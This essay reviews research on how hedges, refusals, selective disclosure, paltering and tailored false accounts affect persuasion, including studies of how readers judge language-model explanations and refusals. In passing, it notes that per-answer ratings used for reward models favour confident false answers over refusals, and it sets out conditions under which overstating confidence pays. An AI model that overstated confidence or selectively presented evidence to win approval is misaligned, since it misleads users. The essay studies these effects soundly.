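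Ratings of advice do not show whether people act on it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested this in 12 further studies with 17,615 participants, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied ...*. In a typical study, people predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess. The guess came either alone or with a range, such as a 75% chance that the teams would score between 30 and 60 points. Participants then submitted either their own prediction or the model's, and earned money if it was close.

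Adding a range to the advice made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose it. The range increased this likelihood in all but one of the 12 studies, though the effect was not always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people who know the future is uncertain may find a single number less credible. A range also lets people see when their own guess is unreasonable.

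Giving a range made people use both good and bad advice more, by about the same amount. An honest explainer therefore loses nothing by giving one, at least in forecasts like these. But as the subset argument implies, an unconstrained explainer can get the same benefit by inventing a range.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sah and colleagues, whose modest advisers also stated their uncertainty in numbers but had less influence when nobody could check them. How the numbers were framed may explain part of the difference. A modest adviser in the weight experiment was only 30% sure of a narrow range, while the football model gave a range wide enough to have a 75% probability. An adviser can often express the same beliefs honestly in either form, for example as a 30% chance that a person weighs 150 to 159 pounds or a 90% chance that the weight is between 130 and 179. The second statement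 makes the adviser sound more knowledgeable, but no experiment described here compares the two directly.

Sporting events are also a favourable case for uncertain advice, because everyone knows that nobody can be sure of the result. A car owner may believe that a good mechanic can say exactly what is wrong, and so take a diagnosis given with 70% confidence as a sign of poor skill. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that such expectations matter only for some people. They tested cognitive reflection, which is how far people question an answer that comes easily to mind. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that the forecaster could be certain.

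Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one to the next. Advisers could seem more expert even with lower average confidence, if it varied more. This should help a well-calibrated explainer, who is sure about some things and doubtful about others. But a preference for moderate confidence does not protect people from being misled. In the experiment with headlines by Danry and colleagues, reflective people were no better than others at resisting deceptive explanations, all of which opened with an unqualified verdict.

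### Hedges and refusals from AI systems

Language models usually write fluently whether or not they are likely to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well readers could tell the difference. After reading a model's explanation of its answer, 301 people estimated the chance that the answer, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, was correct. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which ordinary users do not see.

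The models' internal confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers of the models' normal explanations were more confident in the right answer only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The explanations therefore left out useful information about uncertainty that was present in the models' internal confidence.

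In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer. With all three models, readers believed the answer less at each step down in confidence. Some of the unsure explanations also gave reasons against their own answer, so the hedge was probably not the only cause. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" also reduced reliance on a language model. The same hedges made human advisers look worse in the baseball studies.

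Readers don't necessarily lose anything by believing a hedged explanation less. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, so readers had good reason to doubt their answers. Steyvers and colleagues checked whether hedges could make those doubts more accurate by analysing only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Honest hedges persuade less here because the answers warrant less belief. The explainer loses something only if someone rewards it for being believed, whether or not the answer is right.

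Matching the AI's wording to its confidence made people better at judging the AI, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time, and most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Such people may need a hedge to know when to consult another source, but this benefit could not appear in the experiment because it offered no other source.

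Readers trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation than with the bare statement. An explainer can therefore gain trust by adding words instead of evidence, and an honest explainer who keeps an answer short because little is known may be trusted less. Citing sources does not fully solve the problem. The review of controlled experiments in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) includes evidence that source links can help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust when they support a claim only weakly.

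An AI system can also admit uncertainty by declining to answer. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and geography. Some questions came with a correct answer and others with a false one, all written by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. For four of the five groups, a few questions came with a statement that the AI could not answer. Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale, but they were about 1.6 points more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, also on a five-point scale.

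Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When the AI refused two of 18 questions, saying that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, the same reasons made no reliable difference. Participants also did not rate its other answers as more accurate than those of an AI that never refused. By contrast, Palmeira and Heath found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies. The results may differ because people learn nothing about a question from a refusal but can still use a doubtful forecast.

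The researchers chose at random which questions the AI would refuse, and participants did not learn during the session which answers were false, so they had little chance to see the value of refusals. Even so, average overall ratings of the AI at the end did not differ detectably between the groups, although participants with a strong desire for definite answers gave higher ratings to the AI that never refused. Refusing therefore lowered ratings mostly when people rated one answer at a time, which matters if developers use such ratings to train a reward model.

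### When overstating pays

A small model brings these findings together. Suppose an explainer has probability p of being right and can gain g in approval by leaving out her doubt. If the claim is wrong, someone discovers the error with probability d. She then loses L, on top of whatever an honest explainer would lose for the same mistake. The loss happens only if the claim is wrong and someone finds out, so its expected size is d(1 − p)L. Overstating pays when:

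g > d(1 − p)L

The mechanic has a 70% chance of being right. If she gains g = 0.1 by overstating her confidence and loses L = 1 when an error is discovered, her expected loss is 0.3d, where d is the chance that people discover an error. She therefore benefits from overstating when d is below one third. On average, she gains 0.04 per overstated claim if people discover one error in five, but loses 0.05 if they discover half. These values are only illustrative, and nobody has measured g and L on a common scale.

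With the same g and L, an explainer who is right half the time loses by overstating if people discover more than one in five of the errors. One who is right 90% of the time gains by overstating unless people discover every error. Reliable explainers therefore have the strongest incentive to drop a hedge, because their overstatements are seldom wrong. A good reputation thus does not guarantee well-calibrated claims.

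Overstating a claim can itself make the error less likely to be discovered. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, participants chose to pay for a check on modest advisers 32% of the time and on confident ones 13% of the time. If those rates were the chances of discovering an error, an explainer who assumed the 32% rate for a confident claim would expect overstating to barely break even. At the 13% rate, she would gain about 0.06 per claim. Free feedback can counter this advantage. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, it taught people to rely less on a misleading AI adviser.

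The evidence on g is the most mixed. Competition between advisers seems to raise it, and so does replacing a refusal or an "I'm not sure" with a definite answer. But the studies by Gaertig and Simmons suggest that g is about zero or even negative for probabilities and ranges in forecasts, in which case overstating has no advantage, however rarely people discover errors. An honest explainer can therefore limit her losses by choosing how to express her doubt. If the mechanic is nearly certain that the cause is either the heat shield or the timing chain, she can say so first and then give the shield a 70% chance, which is just as honest as opening with "I'm not sure".

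## How can an explanation mislead using only true facts?

The second mechanic could have made the car owner too sure without saying anything false. Suppose he has traced this kind of rattle to a heat shield twelve times and to a worn timing chain eight times. If he tells the owner only that he has fixed twelve of these rattles by fixing the heat shield, the owner will probably be more confident that the heat shield is to blame than 12 cases out of 20 justify.

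Economists call this selective disclosure, which means showing some true pieces of evidence and leaving out others because of what they would suggest. Psychologists have studied a close relative, paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which requires a false statement, and from lying by omission, in which someone passively lets a mistaken belief stand. The mechanic is doing both selective disclosure and paltering, but either can occur without the other. Selective disclosure doesn't mislead people who know how the explainer chose the evidence and allow for it. A palter may depend only on wording, as when President Bill Clinton said in 1998 that there "is" no sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, which was accurate because the relationship had ended months earlier.

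An honest explainer cannot hide important contrary evidence or lead people to believe something she thinks is false. A rule that forbids only false statements allows both, so GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories under the accuracy rule that Costello and colleagues used.

Many people who would hesitate to lie are willing to palter, or mislead with true statements. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% told Rogers and colleagues that they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright in at least some. About a third considered their palters honest. In an experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could tell the truth or lie that it never had. The other could tell the truth or palter by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started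 without trouble the week before at −5°F. The researchers set the chance of a sale at 30% for the truth, 80% for the lie and 60% for the palter. Although the lie was more likely to sell the car, 71% of those offered the palter chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie.

Because the researchers fixed those chances, the experiment measures willingness to mislead, not how well paltering works. A smaller experiment, in which hired buyers negotiated face to face with 80 students, found that palterers got about as good a deal as liars. But paltering also made talks more likely to collapse, and it damaged the buyer's reputation once the seller found out.

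Other researchers later accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in different papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth says he does not know.

### One positive study out of twenty

A numerical example shows how much selection can matter. Twenty studies test whether some treatment has an effect. If it has none, each study still has a 5% chance of a positive result, and if it has one, each has an 80% chance of detecting it. A reader who starts at 50% sees one positive study and takes it at face value:

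0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 0.94

The two starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel. The reader is now 94% sure that the treatment works.

Now suppose the reader knows that the explainer looked through all twenty studies and had room to show only the best. What matters is no longer how often one study comes out positive, but how often at least one in twenty does. If the effect is real, this is practically certain (1 − 0.20²⁰). If there is no effect, it still happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). The calculation becomes:

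1 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.61

The same study, reported just as accurately, now supports only 61% confidence. How much it should change the reader's confidence depends on how many studies the explainer had to choose from.

| Studies to choose from | Justified belief after seeing one positive study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 50 | 52% |

Reporting all twenty studies would nearly settle the question. About sixteen should be positive if the effect is real, and about one if it isn't. Each positive study multiplies the odds in favour of an effect by 16 (0.80 / 0.05), and each negative one divides them by 4.75 (0.95 / 0.20). One positive and nineteen negatives make the odds about 450 billion to one against an effect. With seven positives the reader should be about 30% sure of an effect, and with eight about 97%. The full set would point the wrong way in fewer than two cases in 100,000,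 assuming the studies are independent and the error rates are right. Real studies often share flaws, so readers should be less sure than these figures suggest.

Even a partial report can be good evidence if it is long enough. When there is no effect, twenty studies produce three or more positive results only 7.5% of the time, so a reader who sees three should be about 93% sure the effect is real.

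### Why hiding evidence should fail

The figure of 61% applies when the explainer had room for only one study. If the reader knows he could have shown all twenty, she should ask why he didn't. The obvious answer is that the other nineteen were negative, and if so, the twenty studies together are overwhelming evidence against his claim.

Suppose inspectors give restaurants hygiene scores from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. A restaurant can hide its certificate but cannot forge one. If no restaurant shows its score, customers expect an average of 3, so restaurants with a 4 or 5 gain by showing theirs. The restaurants still hiding their scores now average 2, so those with a 3 gain by showing theirs too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 do the same. In the end only restaurants with a 1 hide their scores, and customers can infer that any hidden score is a 1. *Inference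 from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) traces this reasoning to 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Economists call this process unravelling. It makes concealment useless even without a law against it. It also protects honest explainers, who lose nothing by showing everything when their rivals have to do the same. But it works only if customers know that every restaurant has a certificate and assume the worst when a restaurant doesn't show it.

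### When nobody knows how much evidence there is

If inspectors have visited only half the restaurants, a restaurant that shows no certificate may not have been inspected. Restaurants that scored 1 or 2 can then withhold their certificates and pass as uninspected. Customers who reason correctly will expect a score of about 2.6 from a restaurant that shows no certificate. This is too high for the restaurants hiding a low score and too low for the uninspected ones, which average 3. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this kind of case in 1985.

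Gao extends the problem to large datasets, where the explainer can drop any observations he likes and the audience doesn't know how many he started with. His best strategy is to make the remaining data look like what he would have if the truth were more favorable to him. For example, suppose 60% of patients improve on a good drug and 40% on a poor one. A company that tests the poor drug on 300 patients will see about 120 improve and 180 not. If it drops 100 of those who did not, it can report that 120 of 200 patients improved, which is what an honest company would report after testing the good drug on 200. Every patient in the report is real, but outsiders can't tell that the company dropped a third of its data.

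In Gao's model, the audience knows that this happens and discounts all such reports. But it confuses explainers who have a lot of data and a weak case with honest ones who have little data and a strong case. This helps the first group and hurts the second, even though the second has disclosed everything. The confusion shrinks as the audience becomes surer how much data the explainer has, and disappears when the audience knows the amount.

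The same transfer happens with the twenty studies. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the explainer ran one study or twenty. She will then see a positive study 90% of the time if the effect is real (the average of 80% and 100%) and about 35% of the time if it is not (the average of 5% and 64%), so she should be 72% sure that the effect is real. If she knew how many studies the explainer had run, she should be 94% sure after one study and 61% sure after a pick from twenty. So although she reasons correctly, the honest explainer persuades her less than his evidence warrants, and the selective one persuades her more.

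### When suspicion hurts the selector

Being free to choose can also hurt an explainer, even one who seldom abuses that freedom. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows this in a model where someone chooses policies to propose rather than evidence to disclose. In the paper's example, a proposer privately knows of eight possible policies and puts one forward. A responder can judge it on its merits only one time in four and otherwise has to accept or reject it blind. About 86% of possible policies would benefit both parties, so their interests mostly agree.

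If the responder always accepted proposals she could not judge, the proposer would too often pick a policy that benefits him at her expense. If she always refused them, she would turn down good offers and he would have no reason to try to make them. In the resulting balance, he proposes something good for both in about 84% of cases, but she accepts only 17% of the proposals she cannot judge. Her refusals are rational because even among policies that benefit both, he picks the one best for him, which leaves her little to gain, while a bad proposal can hurt her a lot.

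The proposer would do about 55% better on average if someone picked one of his eight policies at random, because the responder would then always accept. He would do even better if he could commit to proposing only policies that benefit them both.

The same idea, applied to the twenty studies, helps only explainers who are right. Suppose the explainer lets someone pick a study at random instead of choosing the best one, and the reader knows this. A positive study will raise her belief in the effect to 94%, and a negative one will lower it to 17%. If the effect is real, the study will be positive 80% of the time, so her belief will average 79%, compared with 61% when the explainer chooses. If there is no effect, it will average 21% instead of 39%. An explainer who is confident in his claim should therefore want to give up the choice.

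But the reader has to believe that he really has given it up. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider an expert who publicly commits to one experiment but can run others in private and hide the results. Drug companies are in roughly this position. They register some trials in advance, but doctors may suspect that others exist. Doctors have reason to be suspicious, since an audit cited in the paper found that companies and other sponsors reported on time for only about 41% of 4,209 trials with results due. In the model, such suspicion can leave the expert worse off than if he could promise to run nothing else. The problem disappears if the audience knows exactly how many extra experiments he could run, because he can then run that many uninformative experiments and publish them all to prove that he has hidden nothing.

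### How suspicious people really are

Real audiences are not suspicious enough when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many receivers in a simple game made this mistake unless they got repeated feedback, while senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest. Senders seem to understand better than receivers what silence implies. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which some senders had two facts they could reveal. They expected that revealing one would make receivers more suspicious about the other, so they disclosed more bad news, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

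These experiments concern concealment, where the sender shows less than he could. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared concealment with selection, where the sender fills the available space with his best evidence. In the study, 414 students played a game about an urn that was either red or yellow. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one, and balls marked D were the reverse. A sender saw the urn's colour and several balls drawn from it, and could show a receiver one or three of them. The more confident the receiver was that the urn was red, the more the sender earned. Everyone knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

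The table shows the correlation that theory predicts between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess. A correlation of 1 would mean that receivers always learn the colour, and 0 would mean that they learn nothing.

| Balls the sender can show | No spare balls | 10 to choose from | 50 to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Three | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

Communication gets much worse when the sender chooses from fifty balls, because almost any urn will then yield good ones. But the receiver learns more from the best three of ten balls than from three drawn at random. A red urn yields at least three As in ten draws about 90% of the time, and a yellow urn only about 7%, so a sender who can't show three As probably has a yellow urn. Selection can therefore help the audience, but it harms them when the explainer has far more evidence than he shows.

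Senders who had only as many balls as they could show hid about a third of them. Those with ten or fifty to choose from showed almost as many as they were allowed, and mostly picked the best ones they had. Laws that require a fixed amount of disclosure would therefore do little to prevent this selection, because senders who can select already show about as much as they can. When the urn was yellow, a minority of senders declined to show the balls that would have suggested it was red, although this cost them money.

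Receivers became more sceptical as senders had more balls to choose from, but in every version they still guessed red too readily. Their errors were about as large when senders hid evidence as when senders selected it. Selection distorted their guesses more overall because it was more common. These receivers knew the size of the pool, but the owner listening to a mechanic does not, so her errors could well be larger.

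### True details that carry no information

An explainer can sometimes protect a false belief just by keeping people unsure, and irrelevant facts may do that. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, gave 379 people in an Italian laboratory ten rounds of evidence about which of two possibilities was true. In one version, participants investigated thefts in a small town with two suspects. Each round's clue had a 45% chance of naming the real thief, a 30% chance of naming the other suspect, and a 25% chance of naming neither. Participants knew these figures and earned more for accurate beliefs.

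A clue that names neither suspect is equally likely whoever is guilty, so it should not change anyone's belief about who is guilty. In an introductory example, an artist's sketches of the two suspects looked much alike. Yet participants changed their stated belief after 76% of such clues. The average change was 14 percentage points, including the times they did not change it. They often went back to exactly 50%, even when the earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect.

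For a second group, the researchers kept the story but replaced each empty clue with a message that there was no new information. Beliefs moved by only 5 points on average, and returns to 50% almost disappeared. A third group saw coloured balls instead of a story, with white balls as the uninformative signal, and their beliefs moved by 10 points. A rule of returning to 50% after an empty signal best described the behaviour of 37% of people in the story version, 22% with the balls and 9% with the explicit message.

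The loss also lasted, because when an informative clue followed a return to 50%, participants mostly updated from 50% rather than from their earlier belief. Each clue naming a suspect multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5 (0.45 / 0.30), so someone who has seen three more clues against one suspect than against the other should be about 77% sure. If one irrelevant detail sent that person back to 50%, they might need three further clues against the same suspect to regain that confidence.

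Nobody in the experiment was trying to persuade anyone, and the empty clues appeared at random. Albertazzi and colleagues infer that a communicator could use such details deliberately to delay an unwelcome conclusion, and that fact-checkers would find nothing false. For example, a company accused of selling a dangerous product might fill its reply with accurate but irrelevant history. Because these details move beliefs towards the middle, they help someone who benefits from doubt, but they would not help the mechanic convince the owner that the heat shield is to blame. They could even hurt an honest explainer who adds background to be thorough.

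### Does mentioning contrary evidence cost persuasion?

An honest explainer has to mention important evidence against her conclusion, which a selective one can leave out. Researchers have tested how this affects persuasion by comparing one-sided messages, which give only supporting arguments, with two-sided messages, which also raise the other side. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis and Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis both found that messages that raised an objection and answered it tended to persuade more than one-sided messages, while those that left it unanswered tended to persuade less. O'Keefe did not find this pattern in consumer advertising, where answering the objection made no clear difference, though few studies had tested this. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment with 17 different messages, also found that messages that answered the objection persuaded most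 and those that left it unanswered persuaded least.

The differences are small and unreliable. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed the 107 comparisons from the 1999 review, covering 20,111 people. When both kinds of two-sided message were combined, the average correlation between including the other side and persuading people was −0.002, or practically no effect. A new comparison could plausibly produce a correlation anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. An explainer therefore can't count on gaining or losing by mentioning an objection, and even the advantage of answering it is only a tendency.

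Being open in other ways does not seem to make a message less persuasive on average. *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) considers an advocate who leaves out her overall conclusion in the hope of persuading more people. In the studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed, messages were slightly more persuasive when they stated their conclusion (a correlation of 0.10) or identified their sources of information (0.07). Giving more evidence had a larger effect (0.23), and it was one of only two choices out of 30 that could be expected to help almost every time. This favours an honest explainer who has plenty of evidence, but also a selective one who has plenty to choose from.

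An honest explainer is less persuasive mainly when she has no good answer to the objection. If the first mechanic warns that a worn timing chain can sound much the same, and stops there, the owner may well trust her diagnosis less. If she then runs the engine warm and finds a reason to rule the chain out, she can say so, and mentioning the chain probably won't hurt her case. An unconstrained explainer can invent that reason, or raise only the objections he can easily answer.

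## Why can a false account fit the evidence better than the true one?

An explainer can mislead even people who have all the evidence by giving them a false account of what it means. Suppose the car owner notes whether her car rattles on each of ten cold mornings, and it rattles on six. The honest mechanic tells her that a loose heat shield rattles on about half of cold mornings, mostly at random. The second mechanic now wants to sell her a timing chain. He studies her notes until he finds a combination of damp air, fuel level and parking spot that matches all six mornings, then says that a worn chain rattles in exactly those conditions. He has hidden no evidence, and only his account gives a reason why the car rattled on Tuesday but not on Wednesday.

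Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse this kind of persuasion mathematically. In their model, a persuader and an audience see the same data. The audience already has an account of the data, but adopts the persuader's if it fits at least as well. An account's fit is how probable the data would be if the account were true. The audience cannot think of new accounts, and does not allow for the persuader's motives or for his having seen the data before choosing his account.

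If the shield rattles at random on half of cold mornings, the exact sequence in the owner's notes had a probability of 1 in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰). The second mechanic's account makes that sequence certain, so it fits 1,024 times better. But the true account would have fitted any other sequence just as badly, because it spreads its probability evenly over all 1,024 possible sequences.

The owner could correct for this. If the car had rattled on different mornings, the mechanic could have found a different rule to match, so there are at least 1,024 such rules, one for each possible sequence of mornings with and without a rattle. If she divides her initial belief in such rules equally among them, his gets 1/1,024 of it, which exactly cancels its advantage in fit. The same reasoning reduced the value of one positive study picked from twenty. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that audiences don't make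 this correction, and point out that even social scientists find it hard.

The honest mechanic's attributing part of a pattern to chance is a kind of hedge. But she may lose the argument even if the owner doesn't mind doubt, because her rival explains the part she leaves unexplained.

A false account need not be as contrived as the mechanic's. In the paper's main example, an investor considers an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. In truth, all five had the same chance of success, which could have been anything from 0 to 100%. Under this account, the probability of that record is 1.7%, and the next startup has a 57% chance of success. A persuader claims instead that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups are relevant to the next one. His account raises the forecast to 80% and the probability of the record to 8.3%,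 five times that under the true account. Much of this gain comes from choosing the point of change after seeing the results. If the investor averaged over all four points where a change could have occurred, the probability would be 3.8%, 2.3 times that under the true account.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the same pattern in a popular management book, Jim Collins's *Good to Great*. Collins picked 11 companies that each had 15 years of exceptional share returns and looked for what set them apart. The account that these companies had made a leap fits his data eight times better than the account that their average return never changed. Over nearly 20 further years, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and with those years included, the leap account fits 25% worse than the no-change account. Collins need not have meant to mislead, since a sincere search for patterns can also produce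 an account that fits too well.

### The limit on belief

Fit also limits what a persuader can achieve. Let p be the audience's belief in some conclusion before it considers the data, and F the fit of the account it already holds. The persuader's account has fit F′, and gives the data probability q if the conclusion is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, someone who adopts his account will believe the conclusion with probability:

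q × p / F′

Since q is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, and the audience adopts the account only if F′ is at least F. Therefore:

belief ≤ p / F

Suppose the audience initially gives the conclusion a probability p of 20%. If the true account gives the data a probability of 0.5, a persuader can raise that belief to at most 40%, which is p divided by 0.5. He claims that the data were certain if the conclusion is true and had a 37.5% chance if it is false, so his account also has a fit of 0.5 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375). If the true account gives the data a probability of only 0.1, the same formula gives 200%, so he can make the audience certain. He claims that the data were certain if the conclusion is true and impossible if it is false. This account has a fit of 0.2, which is low but still higher than the true account's 0.1.

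Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate the limit with a broker who wants to sell an investment fund. The investor thinks there is a 20% chance that the fund is good, and will buy if that rises to 50%. He also knows how often good and bad funds produce high or very high returns. The table shows what happens after each kind of return.

| | High return | Very high return |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance if the fund is good** | 60% | 15% |
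| **Chance if the fund is bad** | 20% | 5% |
| **Fit of the investor's account** | 28% | 7% |
| **Belief that the fund is good, without the broker** | 43% | 43% |
| **Highest belief the broker can produce** | 71% | 100% |

Both returns are three times as likely from a good fund as from a bad one, so they are equally strong evidence, and neither justifies buying. But very high returns are rarer, which lets the broker exaggerate more about what they show. After a very high return, she can claim that only good funds ever achieve one, and the investor will believe her completely.

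For the same reason, more data can make people easier to mislead. Any particular long record is improbable, so each further result that people can interpret in several ways makes the true account fit less well. In the earlier example, a full report of twenty studies nearly settled the question, but only because everyone agreed on what a positive study meant. A long political career gives both supporters and opponents plenty to reinterpret, but neither side can reinterpret the fact that a would-be US president is 29 when the minimum age is 35.

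The limit assumes an audience willing to consider any account, and most people are less open than that. The investor who would consider only a change in the entrepreneur's luck or skill ended up at 80%, while one who would consider anything could end up at 99%.

### Fit against movement

The better an account fits the data, the less it can change what people believe. Data that were bound to occur whether or not a conclusion is true are no evidence about it. An account's fit, meaning the probability it gives the data, can be at most 1 divided by the factor by which it raises belief in a conclusion. The limit is one half for an account that raises belief from 20% to 40%, and one fifth for one that raises it from 20% to 100%. This is why a single successful free throw isn't a convincing argument that a basketball player is the next LeBron James. Such players are so rare that if they were the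 only ones who could make free throws, almost every attempt would miss. An account that claimed this would therefore fit the successful shot badly.

When two persuaders want opposite conclusions, each can counter the other with an account that fits the evidence better but changes the audience's beliefs less. In the model, the audience ends up accepting that the data were inevitable and returning to its original beliefs. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could thus cancel out all the evidence that is open to interpretation, leaving jurors with their first impressions.

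An honest explainer is at a disadvantage in such a contest even when she only wants people to reach the right belief. In the startup example, the right forecast is 57%, and one false account leads to exactly the same beliefs as the true one but fits the record 29 times better. A rival can push the forecast up to 99% against someone who gives the true account, but only to 76% against someone who gives the false one. The subset argument applies here too, because only an unconstrained explainer may give the false account.

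### Financial advisers in the laboratory

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested these ideas with 720 people recruited online, half acting as financial advisers and half as investors. Each pair saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that its chance of success had been constant before the change and constant after it. The investor had to estimate the current chance. The adviser sent the investor three claims: when the change had happened, the chance of success before it, and the chance since.

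Only the investor's estimate of the current chance affected anyone's pay. A third of the advisers earned more if the estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew this but did not know which kind of adviser they had.

Half the advisers knew the true figures, and the other half knew no more than the investors. In both cases, investors' estimates moved in the direction their adviser wanted. Investors paired with an uninformed adviser knew the adviser had no extra information, so the advice could affect them only by changing how they read the record. That effect was modest, at 4.8 percentage points according to the plan for a later experiment (Barron and Fries, 2025, *Narrative Persuasion 3*).

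Advisers also changed their account of the past to fit their forecasts. For example, an adviser who wanted a high estimate could claim that the chief executive changed in an earlier year, so that more of the good years fell under the new chief executive. That left the old chief executive with a worse record, so the adviser would also claim a lower chance of success before the change. On average, advisers who wanted high estimates did claim a higher chance of success after the change, and a lower one before it, than advisers who wanted low estimates.

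The 360 people in the uninformed version then played five more rounds, in which a computer sent a rival account. The human adviser saw it before writing her own, and the investor chose between the two without knowing which was which. In the first of these rounds the computer told the exact truth, and investors still chose the human's account 49% of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. A third of the human advisers wanted the investor to be accurate, so the 49% is not the rate at which lies beat the truth.

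In the other four rounds, the computer always gave the true current chance but varied the history behind it. Sometimes it gave the date and earlier chance that best fitted the record, and sometimes random ones. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account when the computer's history fitted well. The record and the computer's forecast were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the history. This difference may understate the effect of fit, because human advisers responded to a well-fitting computer history by making their own accounts fit better. They also made less biased forecasts, as expected from the trade-off between fit and movement.

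Even so, 7.8 points is far less than we would see if people always adopted the account that fits better, as the model assumes. It also doesn't measure how much persuasiveness an explainer loses by being honest. The computer that gave the best-fitting history argued for a true conclusion but was free to give a false history, and Barron and Fries compared it with a computer that gave random histories, not one that gave the real history.

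### Detail and simplicity

A sensible judge would also ask how plausible each account was before the evidence came in. Adding detail can make an account fit the evidence better, but each added detail makes the whole account less likely to be true. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the heat shield is loose, and one loose shield in ten has bolts from a bad batch. The second mechanic's original story, that the shield is loose and the bolts are from a bad batch, then has a probability of only 7%.

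People often overlook that adding details to an account cannot make it more likely to be true, and usually makes it less likely. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

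Some critics argue that students took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, but this cannot explain another of the paper's results. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. Each group saw only one version, and the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%). The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a lawyer who guesses at a missing motive can likewise make a case more convincing but less likely to be true.

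People also like explanations with few causes. In experiments that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, participants diagnosed aliens with invented diseases. An alien's two symptoms could come from one disease or from two. Participants preferred the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose two, though they did choose two when the probabilities clearly favoured it. Some who chose an unlikely single disease later overestimated how common it was.

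These two tendencies are compatible, because a story can have a single cause and many details about how it works. The bad batch of bolts, for example, explains both the owner's rattle and the dozen repairs the mechanic says he has done this month. The truth is often harder to tell this way, because several unrelated causes may each contribute a little and chance may account for the rest. Someone who knew the true probabilities might still accept an explanation with several causes, as Lombrozo's participants did, but a car owner seldom knows them.

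### Audiences who know the motive

The model's audience is unusually trusting, and a real one may discount a story that serves the person telling it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a simple form of suspicion, in which people require a biased persuader's account to fit much better than their own. If it must fit five times as well, the limit on belief becomes p / (5F). In the earlier example, with p at 20% and F at 0.1, the persuader can raise belief to only 40% instead of 100%. But if the true account gives the data a probability of 0.04 or less, he can still make people certain. People this suspicious would also reject accurate accounts from anyone they thought biased.

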